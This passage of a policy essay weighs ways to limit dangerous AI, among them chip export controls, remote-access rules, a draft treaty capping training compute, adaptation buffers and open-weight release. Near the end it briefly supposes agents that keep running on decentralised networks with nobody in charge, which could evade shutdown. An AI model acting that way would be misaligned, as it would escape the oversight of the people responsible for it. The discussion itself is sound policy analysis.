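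Whether surveillance would work well enough is also doubtful. If a million builders each posed a one-in-a-million risk per year, cutting the total yearly risk from 63 percent to 1 percent would require the authorities to stop about 99 percent of attempts, which would be a heavy practical burden. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* (Tabarrok, 2022) suggests that a global surveillance state might fail to reduce existential risk and could increase it, whereas broad and fast technological progress could make a black ball less likely. Bostrom thinks a state making full use of existing technology could prevent a considerable share of these attacks. He expects the public to accept the errors once the danger is obvious, and writes that after the loss of a few great cities there would probably be strong support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

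Bostrom argues that if governments wait for a clear warning before building a surveillance system, they could be too late, because a reliable system would take many years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to respond. He adds that decades of obvious nuclear danger during the Cold War produced only limited disarmament.

Nielsen is extremely reluctant to accept surveillance of whole populations, but he asks whether people could design it to protect liberty. He is surprised by how little harm Apple, Google and the US National Security Agency seem to have done with what they know about individuals. He suggests outside oversight, competition, and dividing the work among organizations with different motives. He calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance", by which he means surveillance with strong guarantees rather than a mathematical proof. He does not have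 a worked-out design.

Bostrom would start with narrower measures, such as background checks for staff in some laboratories, better tracking of key materials, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that customers no longer buy their own synthesis machines. Each company would provide a bounded service, much like the AI services Drexler had in mind. These measures protect only against dangers that someone has foreseen, so Bostrom still sees a case for the general system.

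## The view that the number of builders can be kept small

Bostrom suggests that only a few supervised companies should make DNA to order. The authorities could then watch a handful of suppliers instead of everyone who might misuse the product. Some writers on AI want to restrict inputs such as advanced chips and the weights of strong models in the same way, which is possible for now because few organisations can supply them. Some of these writers would keep dangerous AI away from terrorists while the leading countries go on developing it, and others would halt the development of stronger AI everywhere.

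### Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists

The best-known plan of the first kind is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect rival states to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance. Terrorist groups and small pariah states are less predictable, so the plan is to limit what they can do.

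Governments would treat advanced chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would apply for a licence that names the chips, the recipient and any planned transfer. Inspectors would visit data centres and check that chips declared broken are destroyed rather than secretly resold. New firmware could let a chip estimate its location from the time signals take to reach it from several known places. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could switch itself off. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these measures to reduce smuggling but not end it.

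The comparison with uranium holds in some respects. Few companies can make the chips, and the correlation between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests is reportedly over 95 percent. But unlike uranium, chips can be used over the internet, so a customer anywhere can use a chip in Malaysia. The number of chips needed for a model of a given strength also keeps falling.

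To protect weights, AI companies would give access only to staff who need it, vet employees more strictly and watch for insiders who might leak them. Hendrycks and colleagues want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists. They think stopping a superpower's spies is unrealistic, partly because American companies would have to remove many foreign researchers they depend on. In their view, publishing the weights of a model that could help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival state, because terrorists could download the published weights. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

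Companies would also control who can use their closed models and for what purposes. For example, a virologist could get help with hazardous work after an identity check, but a new anonymous account could not. The proposal would also make developers partly liable for serious harm done with their models, which would give them a reason to keep improving these safeguards.

Most builders would hardly notice these controls. The number of people running general agents could keep growing, as long as few of them had an agent that could help make a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as a temporary measure that would give governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment.

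### The American rule on remote access to chips

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but its rules left a large gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, decided in 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A data centre could therefore let a customer use chips remotely even where shipping the same chips to that customer would have required a licence, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

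American policy on chip exports both loosened and tightened during 2026. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China by replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters in new guidance that they still needed licences to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever those companies operate.

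*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a new rule on remote access that took effect on November 19. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A subsidiary based elsewhere counts if its ultimate parent is based in one of those places. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a standard measure of chip speed. An H100 is rated at 15,824, so the limit is about 758 H100s.

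The rule adds up the capacity of linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading one customer's work over several sites. It also applies when someone who already has the chips starts using them for such customers. Data centres already serving these customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, where officials fear diversion, unless the buyer is a qualifying company with American headquarters.

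The remote-access rule still doesn't cover smaller amounts of computing power, and 758 H100s are a lot for someone who only wants to run agents. They would fill more than 90 eight-chip machines and could even train a fairly strong model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* that DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.788 million chip-hours, using a restricted version of the H100. At that rate, training V3 on 758 chips would take about five months.

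The remote-access rule also does not cover customers based in most other countries, whatever they intend to do. It does not protect model weights either, and it removes an export classification for them that the Biden administration created in January 2025 and the Trump administration chose not to enforce.

These omissions fit the rule's purpose, which, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to stop people from getting around existing chip restrictions through data centres in third countries. The rule is much better suited to slowing large Chinese developers than to stopping a small group. But Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so slowing those companies could also delay the models that everyone else can download.

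### A halt to stronger models

Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, expect that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. To prevent this, four of the institute's researchers drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, each of which could veto the coalition's decisions. Development of superintelligence would halt until researchers knew how to build it safely, possibly for decades.

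The draft sorts training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

| Training run | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | None |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors on site, approved methods only |
| Over 10^24 operations | Ban |
| Over 10^23 operations of further training on a model from before the agreement | Ban |

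These limits are strict. The proposed ban starts at 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law, and DeepSeek-V3 would exceed it, having taken about 3 × 10^24 to train. Other treaty proposals also tend to set lower thresholds than existing law, according to the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025). Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They chose low limits because they think setting them too high could be fatal.

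To enforce the limits, states would have 120 days to place every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in declared facilities that inspectors can visit. The owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden clusters through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, so they would need about two years to perform 10^24, and a banned run on an undeclared cluster would be very slow. A group might try to link many small clusters over the internet. The draft would treat the linked chips as one cluster, but enforcers would have to discover the link.

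Under the halt, a builder with a single eight-chip machine could still run agents on existing models, so the halt would limit how strong agents become more than how many there are. Scher and colleagues accept that it can't stop people from using weights that are already public. If someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control inference as well, which would be more invasive. Since Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025, developers have released stronger open-weight models.

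### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold each year as algorithms improve. A model that takes C operations to train today would then take C/3^t operations after t years. This weakens both the limit on training and the limit on undeclared chips:

| Years from now | Operations needed to match a model that takes 10^24 today | H100s needed to match what 16 can do today |
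|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10^21 | 0.07 |

After five years, someone could train the once-banned model without telling anybody, because the training would fall below the level at which monitoring starts. A good gaming computer can provide a fifteenth of an H100's computing power. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

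A limit set in dollars weakens faster, because chips get cheaper too. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues assume, a training run that costs $1 million today would cost about $66,000 in two years. How many more actors could afford it depends on how budgets are distributed. Suppose ten times as many organisations can afford a model when its price falls to a tenth. If ten can afford a model today, about 150 could in two years and about 2,300 in four.

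Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, and *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), an earlier draft, would have states meet at least once a year to review it. But a lower threshold catches more harmless work. To offset five years of progress, monitoring would have to start at about 4 × 10^19 operations instead of 10^22. Sixteen H100s can perform that many in about 40 minutes, so inspectors would be dealing with student projects.

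Meanwhile, as budgets rise, regulators face pressure to raise thresholds so that they have fewer models to deal with. California's threshold is already too high to cover some frontier models.

The other way to keep a threshold effective is to slow the progress that weakens it, so the draft treaty restricts research as well as chips. The proposal's main concern is sudden advances, because a steady threefold improvement each year would at least give governments some warning. It cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A method that did not use deep learning at all might need so few chips that the whole monitoring system would fail.

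### How research limits would work

The draft would ban research that makes general AI more capable or helps people evade monitoring. It would allow AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars, much as Drexler's bounded services would require. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Governments would interview them, encourage whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also check the medium-sized training runs that remained legal for unfamiliar methods, which would suggest that someone had been doing banned research.

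This would be much harder to verify than the location of chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s needs a large building and power supply, but a better training algorithm can start as an idea and a few pages of code. Researchers can also test some of the most relevant improvements on small machines. Sanderson and colleagues used very small language models to test methods that work about equally well at any scale, and found that a combination of them was worth up to 3.5 times as much computation. Experiments like these could stay well below the draft's limits.

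Tracking human specialists may soon be less useful, since AI agents can already train other models, as they did in the *RSI Arena* trial. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem. They wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate much of AI research, because automated researchers could make up for a shortage of chips by finding better algorithms. A halt that began now would probably have to restrict how people use existing agents, which the draft mostly avoids.

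The authors admit that restricting research is controversial and "normally a bad idea". The world would give up some benefits of AI, and the United States would give up its lead. But they argue that if only chips were limited, capabilities would keep rising through better algorithms. The case for restricting research holds if one accepts that a single superintelligent system could kill everyone. Someone mainly worried about fraud or ordinary hacking would find the losses hard to justify.

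### Other objections and replies

Neither kind of control can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Both groups of authors accept this and would concentrate on the next dangerous capability. Since open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, governments would have to agree on a ban soon after a closed model reached that capability, and China would have to enforce it on its own companies. Hendrycks and colleagues think China might agree out of self-interest, because terrorists with a powerful model would threaten it too. They point out that the United States worked with the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Weak builders could also train small models on the outputs of strong ones, without stealing any weights.

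Another common objection is that chip controls push rivals to become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, though it was trained with about an eleventh of the chip time and on less powerful chips. Sanderson and colleagues conclude that export controls can't completely stop a country from building models near the frontier. But the comparison does not show that the controls caused the efficiency, since companies with plenty of chips also want cheaper training. Some people also doubt DeepSeek's figures. DeepSeek's own chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem, but the bans on advanced chips were, so the controls were probably holding it back.

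Some of the largest algorithmic gains also depend on having many chips. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that replacing earlier designs with the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in computation, which is much higher than the estimate Scher and colleagues use. But the earlier designs were more efficient in small models, so a builder with few chips would benefit much less from an advance like that, even after reading about it. Chip limits can therefore slow a rival considerably without stopping it.

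Scher and colleagues also consider whether their plan would help authoritarian governments, since it concentrates chips in a few places and tracks researchers. They answer that continuing on the current path is more dangerous, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligent system. The monitoring would be much narrower than Bostrom's panopticon as long as dangerous training needed specialised chips, but not if consumer computers became powerful enough to do it.

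Governments may not agree to a treaty. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that AI is harder to control by treaty than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, because its civilian and military uses are hard to separate and the barriers to entry are low. He goes too far in treating verification as impossible, since large data centres are hard to hide. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages. Delay would weaken their proposed limit. If negotiations took five years and their assumptions still held, the same limit of 10^24 operations would by then permit models as capable as those that take about 2.4 × 10^26 today.

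## The view that society should adapt to many builders

If a limit on computation becomes mostly ineffective within five years, the abilities it covers will eventually spread. Some writers conclude that controls can only delay this, and that governments should use the delay to make hospitals, power grids and other targets harder to attack. They accept that AI will help some people attempt terrible things. But they doubt that anyone can keep the number of capable builders small for long, and several think that trying would itself cause harm.

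Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, illustrate how fast access to a given level of AI ability spreads. Two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3. A rule covering every model above some fixed level of ability would therefore apply to smaller and smaller companies, and might one day apply to private citizens.

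### The adaptation buffer

Export controls can reduce the number of organisations able to gather hundreds of thousands of chips for the next frontier model, but they can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement. AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), argues that this matters because an AI needs a fixed level of ability to help a novice hack a power grid or make smallpox, and the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling. She compares this to a nuclear weapon that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start with the enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

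Toner would instead use the delay between when the first model with a dangerous ability appears and when such models become widely available. She calls this delay an adaptation buffer. While it lasts, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

Suppose a closed model can break into a common type of power-station controller, and open-weight models can do the same nine months later. If utilities need fifteen months from the closed model's success to replace the controllers, some stations will be exposed to attackers using open-weight models for six months. Delaying the open-weight models by three months would halve that period. Tests that predicted the ability three months before the closed model had it would eliminate the rest, as long as the utilities acted on the prediction. Toner supports both kinds of measure, so she does not object when companies keep their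 newest models private for a while, though she does object to trying to keep an ability from everyone indefinitely.

For cybersecurity, her suggestions include teaching infrastructure operators about the attacks they are likely to face, building the abilities of the best models into common defensive software, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, she lists disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, and drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch. Much of her list needs no AI, whereas Drexler's defenders depend on having better AI than the attackers.

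The buffer can also fail if a new technique suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." She still prefers this approach to seriously trying to stop dangerous abilities from spreading at all, which she expects would be ineffective and harmful to freedom.

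### How adaptation would work

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without trying to change whether the capability exists or who has it. They compare it with climate policy, where some money goes into cutting emissions and some into adapting to a warmer world. The OECD has estimated that adaptation gets 27 percent of climate finance.

Proponents of adaptation divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on models act on the first two stages, and adaptation acts on the other three. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails that trick a weapons manufacturer's staff into revealing their passwords. The company could avoid some attacks by hiding staff contact details. It could defend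 against others by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It could limit the damage from a successful theft by keeping some false documents on its servers, so that a foreign buyer would not know which designs to trust.

The same three kinds of measure apply to larger threats:

| Threat | Avoid dangerous use | Defend against the initial harm | Remedy the wider effects |
|---|---|---|---|
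| Cyberattack on infrastructure | Detect intruders early; prosecute across borders | Find and patch flaws with AI; share warnings | Backup power; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |
| Election manipulation | Criminalise interference; check that account holders are human | Public awareness campaigns; tools that detect AI-made media | Open investigations; in extreme cases, a new election |
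| Important decisions left to AI | Limit automation where the stakes are high | Require human approval; audit decisions | Remove harmful systems from their roles; share incident reports |

Bernardi and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not rank them. A society chooses among them through a separate cycle, in which it assesses the risks and possible responses, carries out some of the responses, and measures whether they worked. It then repeats the cycle, because both AI and its uses will have changed. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it can do this well.

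People have adapted to dangerous technologies before. In Britain, speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce pedestrian deaths. But governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and they may have only months to respond to AI. There is also little evidence yet that adaptation measures work against AI-enabled harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build resilience as "uneven and largely untested".

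### Why restrictions could make society more brittle

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to transform society gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, they argue that the main defences against misuse belong downstream of the model, where attackers try to use its output.

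Supporters of this view argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. An attacker may ask it to summarise someone's social media posts and then to write a persuasive email, and a marketing company might ask for the same things. Only the attacker's software contains the full plan. The model can't refuse all such requests without becoming useless to honest people, but accepting them would help the attacker. Email filters and secure browsers avoid this problem because they can block the attack whoever wrote the message.

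Narayanan and Kapoor also think that keeping powerful AI in a few hands creates new weaknesses. If thousands of products rely on one model, a flaw in that model affects them all, much as computer worms once spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. A government that relied on restrictions might neglect other defences and be badly exposed when somebody leaked the weights or found a cheaper way to train a similar model. Fewer outside researchers would be able to study the strongest models. The point about shared flaws also applies to open models, however, since many agents run on copies of the same few.

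Their best historical evidence comes from software. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 follow-up, they point out that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone could download these tools, and they became a standard part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions cause some harm. Teenagers brought down major shopping sites in the early years of the web, and schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended today.

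One can accept this policy without expecting AI to be a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of the original essay, calls its premise deeply wrong but says its policy conclusions may be right, because defenders can't safely slow down while their adversaries speed up.

### The case for open models

Many people who make or sell products based on open-weight models argue that publishing weights helps defenders. In July 2026, a group of companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to American policymakers. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to simulate attacks and find flaws, and that outsiders can't always tell when a closed model has failed. They concede that a developer loses control of weights once it releases them. Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models.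 The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI, and read the letter as an attempt to head off a government ban.

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) argues that access might favour defence because defenders greatly outnumber attackers and have far more chips. Defenders also control the software under attack, so they can check it with AI before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so Saxe thinks defenders have more to gain from new tools. These advantages belong to defenders as a group, but a town's water company may have no security staff and would gain nothing from a model that nobody there knows how to use.

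Nathan Lambert, who helped build the open OLMo models, has made the case most persistently. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with very strong hacking skills, in April 2026, he responded in his newsletter with *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. He called the delay before open models catch up a "total blessing", because it gives people time to study new abilities before they spread. Organisations could then fine-tune open models to strengthen their own software. He also estimated that running a model of that size would take on the order of 100 H100 GPUs and cost about $10,000 a day, which means that far fewer people could run one than download it. He admitted that these were rough guesses and that hacking might prove a reason to withhold some models, a question he returned to that October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*.

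The cost of running a large model limits small defenders as well as small attackers. It also weakens the claim that publishing weights makes AI available to everyone, though companies that host open models can spread the cost over many customers.

In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert argued that an American ban on open models would leave bad actors free to use models published elsewhere, while law-abiding Americans lost access. He wrote that only a global agreement could limit open models, and that the world was not close to one. This is a strong argument against a ban by one country, but Scher and colleagues would agree, which is why they want a treaty.

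Open models may also keep a few companies from gaining too much power. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects to a handful of private companies deciding who may work on frontier AI. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, call open models the only counterweight for startups, universities and businesses that want an alternative to Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone who doubts that open models improve security could still support them for this reason.

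*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from Thinking Machines, a company that publishes its own models, takes a middle position and proposes widening access in stages. A developer might begin with monitored access and access for approved defenders, then publish the weights once tests and the state of society's defences justified it. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) likewise holds that a model too dangerous for a badly prepared society can be acceptable in a well-prepared one. But people everywhere can download a published model, so a developer would have to consider the least prepared countries as well as its own.

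### Harms that nobody can patch

A software company can send one fix to every customer, but a treatment for a new pathogen takes far longer to reach everyone and can't help those who have already died. Bernardi and colleagues recognise that adaptation may come too late when damage is irreversible. In *You can't patch yesterday's AI*, Mcmurchie (2026) adds that better safeguards on future models don't make old ones safer, and that the old models' biological knowledge could be just as deadly in 2035.

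Kapoor and Narayanan reply that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a weapon, not just instructions. Governments can act on these now by screening DNA orders, tracking dangerous materials and asking trusted experts to look for gaps. The United States has begun to do some of this. According to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026), its AI Action Plan requires federally funded researchers to buy DNA from suppliers with robust screening.

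This reply is convincing about materials and equipment, but less so about skill, since a good enough agent might coach a novice through the work. A rule for federally funded researchers also does not bind private buyers. Narayanan and Kapoor say that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. They may be right about what to call the risk, but the danger still grows if AI lets more people act on that information. The closest equivalent to a patch would be masks and broad antiviral drugs, which can work against pathogens not yet identified. Governments would have to stockpile them before an attack, and developing new drugs can take longer than the buffer lasts.

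Agents that keep themselves running pose a different problem, because a court can't deter an agent that has no operator. Running a strong model on a large scale currently requires specialised chips, usually in a data centre that the authorities can find. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, warn that a network of volunteers' computers might one day train or run models with nobody in charge. If some machines left, others could take over their work. Developers of such networks know about this "no off-switch" problem but had no clear solution in 2025, when no training network was fully decentralised.

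Narayanan and Kapoor expect the defences that keep out human attackers to help against uncontrolled agents too. Such an agent still needs computers, accounts and money, which banks and hosting companies can refuse to supply. They add that organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a badly behaved system would fail early. A careful bank would probably run such tests, but a hobbyist might not. Toner does not claim adaptation would work against AI systems that people can't control, because humanity has no experience with machines smarter than itself.

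Narayanan and Kapoor also admit that promoting open models could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but no one could recall the models already published by then.

### Punishing harmful acts and leaving most builders alone

On this view, the law should focus on what people do with AI. Someone who used an agent to commit fraud would be guilty of fraud, but someone who built the same agent to run an online shop would not need a licence. Bernardi and colleagues suggest that governments may have to criminalise certain harmful uses of advanced AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a precedent from 1995, when Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower law that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

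They object to broad restrictions because the burden falls on people who make useful tools rather than on the criminals who misuse them. They would still require some developers to be open about their systems and to report serious failures. Others who favour adaptation want more control over the strongest models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, argues that preparation must reinforce governance of the models, not replace it.

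Since punishment does not deter everyone, this approach depends on making attacks difficult. Much of that work would fall to software companies, hospital managers, DNA suppliers and banks rather than the police. More harmless builders would add little to this work, but someone would have to pay to protect the weakest targets. Kapoor and Narayanan think this helps explain why governments have done so little. A president can restrict a few AI companies by executive order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and utilities requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which they admit the US federal government does not do well.

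## How fast the price of AI capability is falling

Defenders have more time to prepare for a new AI ability if it stays expensive for longer. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimated that the cost of running models to reach a given level of performance on test questions has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. The costs of training a model and of running an agent for days follow different trends, and the evidence on them is weaker.

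### The price of a test score

Roodman used five benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. For each score on each test, he worked out the lowest cost of reaching it at different dates. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, so after a year it was about a thirteenth of the original (0.53^4).

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of the report, gives the example of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored about the same for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. That is roughly 80-fold a year, much faster than the average decline.

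Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new. At first they drop by 66 percent a quarter, which is equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later they drop by 32 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability, until competitors match it. The rate also varies by subject. Prices fall 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics and 7- to 10-fold for game puzzles. If dangerous abilities follow the same pattern, much of the fall in price will come in the first year, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

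According to the same summary, AI is getting cheaper four times as fast as DNA sequencing, six times as fast as computing, 18 times as fast as lithium batteries, and 54 times as fast as electricity did in the century up to 1973. These multiples appear to compare exponential rates. At a sixth of AI's rate, computing would get about 1.5 times cheaper each year, close to the 1.49-fold annual gain in chip performance per dollar in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

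### Why estimates differ

In an earlier study, Epoch AI found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It compared prices per token, which can mislead because models use very different numbers of tokens to answer the same question. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 percent. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost roughly three times as much, but the total cost still fell to about a third.

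Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by multiplying each model's token price by the number of tokens it used on a whole benchmark. They took past prices from archived pages of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and fitted this equation:

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

The logit, ln(score / (1 − score)), gives more weight to small gains near 0 or 100 percent. The coefficient β₂ measures how fast the price changes over time, t, at a fixed score. Among models that beat earlier ones on price or score, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

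These figures conflict less with Roodman's than they appear to. The 90 percent confidence interval for mathematics runs from 5.3-fold to 25.9-fold, which includes 13-fold, and the upper end of the interval for GPQA Diamond is 11.5-fold. The average also depends on how many of the scores are new. In *The Price of Progress*, prices fell 31-fold a year for the best group of models on GPQA Diamond and only 1.7-fold for the worst. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, gives an estimate of about 30-fold a year, which is also within the range for newer abilities.

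The prices customers pay have fallen more slowly. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending. American firms on its platform paid an average of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 and 68 cents by September, a decline of about threefold a year. This average does not hold model ability constant. It rose for a while when Anthropic and OpenAI launched new top models, and fell partly because firms moved staff to cheaper ones.

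### Hardware, algorithms and competition

*The Price of Progress* separates the causes by looking at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer them, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. If their price falls, the likely reason is better technology. Dividing that fall by the improvement in hardware leaves the part due to algorithms. Dividing the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models gives a rough figure for competition. The paper's estimates then break down as follows:

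| Part of the yearly fall in price | GPQA Diamond | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 1.4-fold | 1.4-fold |
| Algorithms | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| Competition | 1.2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Total (the three multiplied) | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

"Algorithms" here includes better training data and distillation, in which developers train a small model on a stronger model's outputs. The figure for competition is the least reliable because it would also include the effect of any technical lead that closed models have.

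The performance per dollar of AI hardware improves in jumps. Epoch AI found that it barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI also calculates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 for 5.5 times the P100's 2016 price, after inflation.

A company can also change a price without changing the model, as OpenAI did when it cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 percent. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's summary, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors are covering large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. Prices could rise again if investors stopped paying. Subsidies should matter less for open-weight models, whose hosts have little markup to give up and can't easily sell below cost for long.

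The open-weight trend is therefore the relevant one for anyone who wants to avoid a provider's supervision. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year on both tests. Firms that don't mind supervision can use whichever model is cheapest. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they appear because frontier models are becoming cheaper as well as smarter. OpenAI's finance chief said that Luna costs less than some Chinese open-weight models, and only 3.6 percent of businesses on Ramp's platform use open-source or Chinese models. If closed models stay cheap, most builders will have a reason to keep using models that a provider can cut off, which would make enforcement easier. That advantage may not last, however, as open models were still the best value at low and middling prices in November 2025.

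### The cost of training

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, or about 1.7-fold a year. Estimates for recent language models are higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability, C. They related it to the number of operations used in training, F:

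C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain in capability from more computation, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models of the same generation share a training method. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Each year, a developer could therefore reach the same capability with about one-sixth of the computation needed the year before (a factor of e^(0.297/0.168)). But k varied greatly between the three generations, so the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold.

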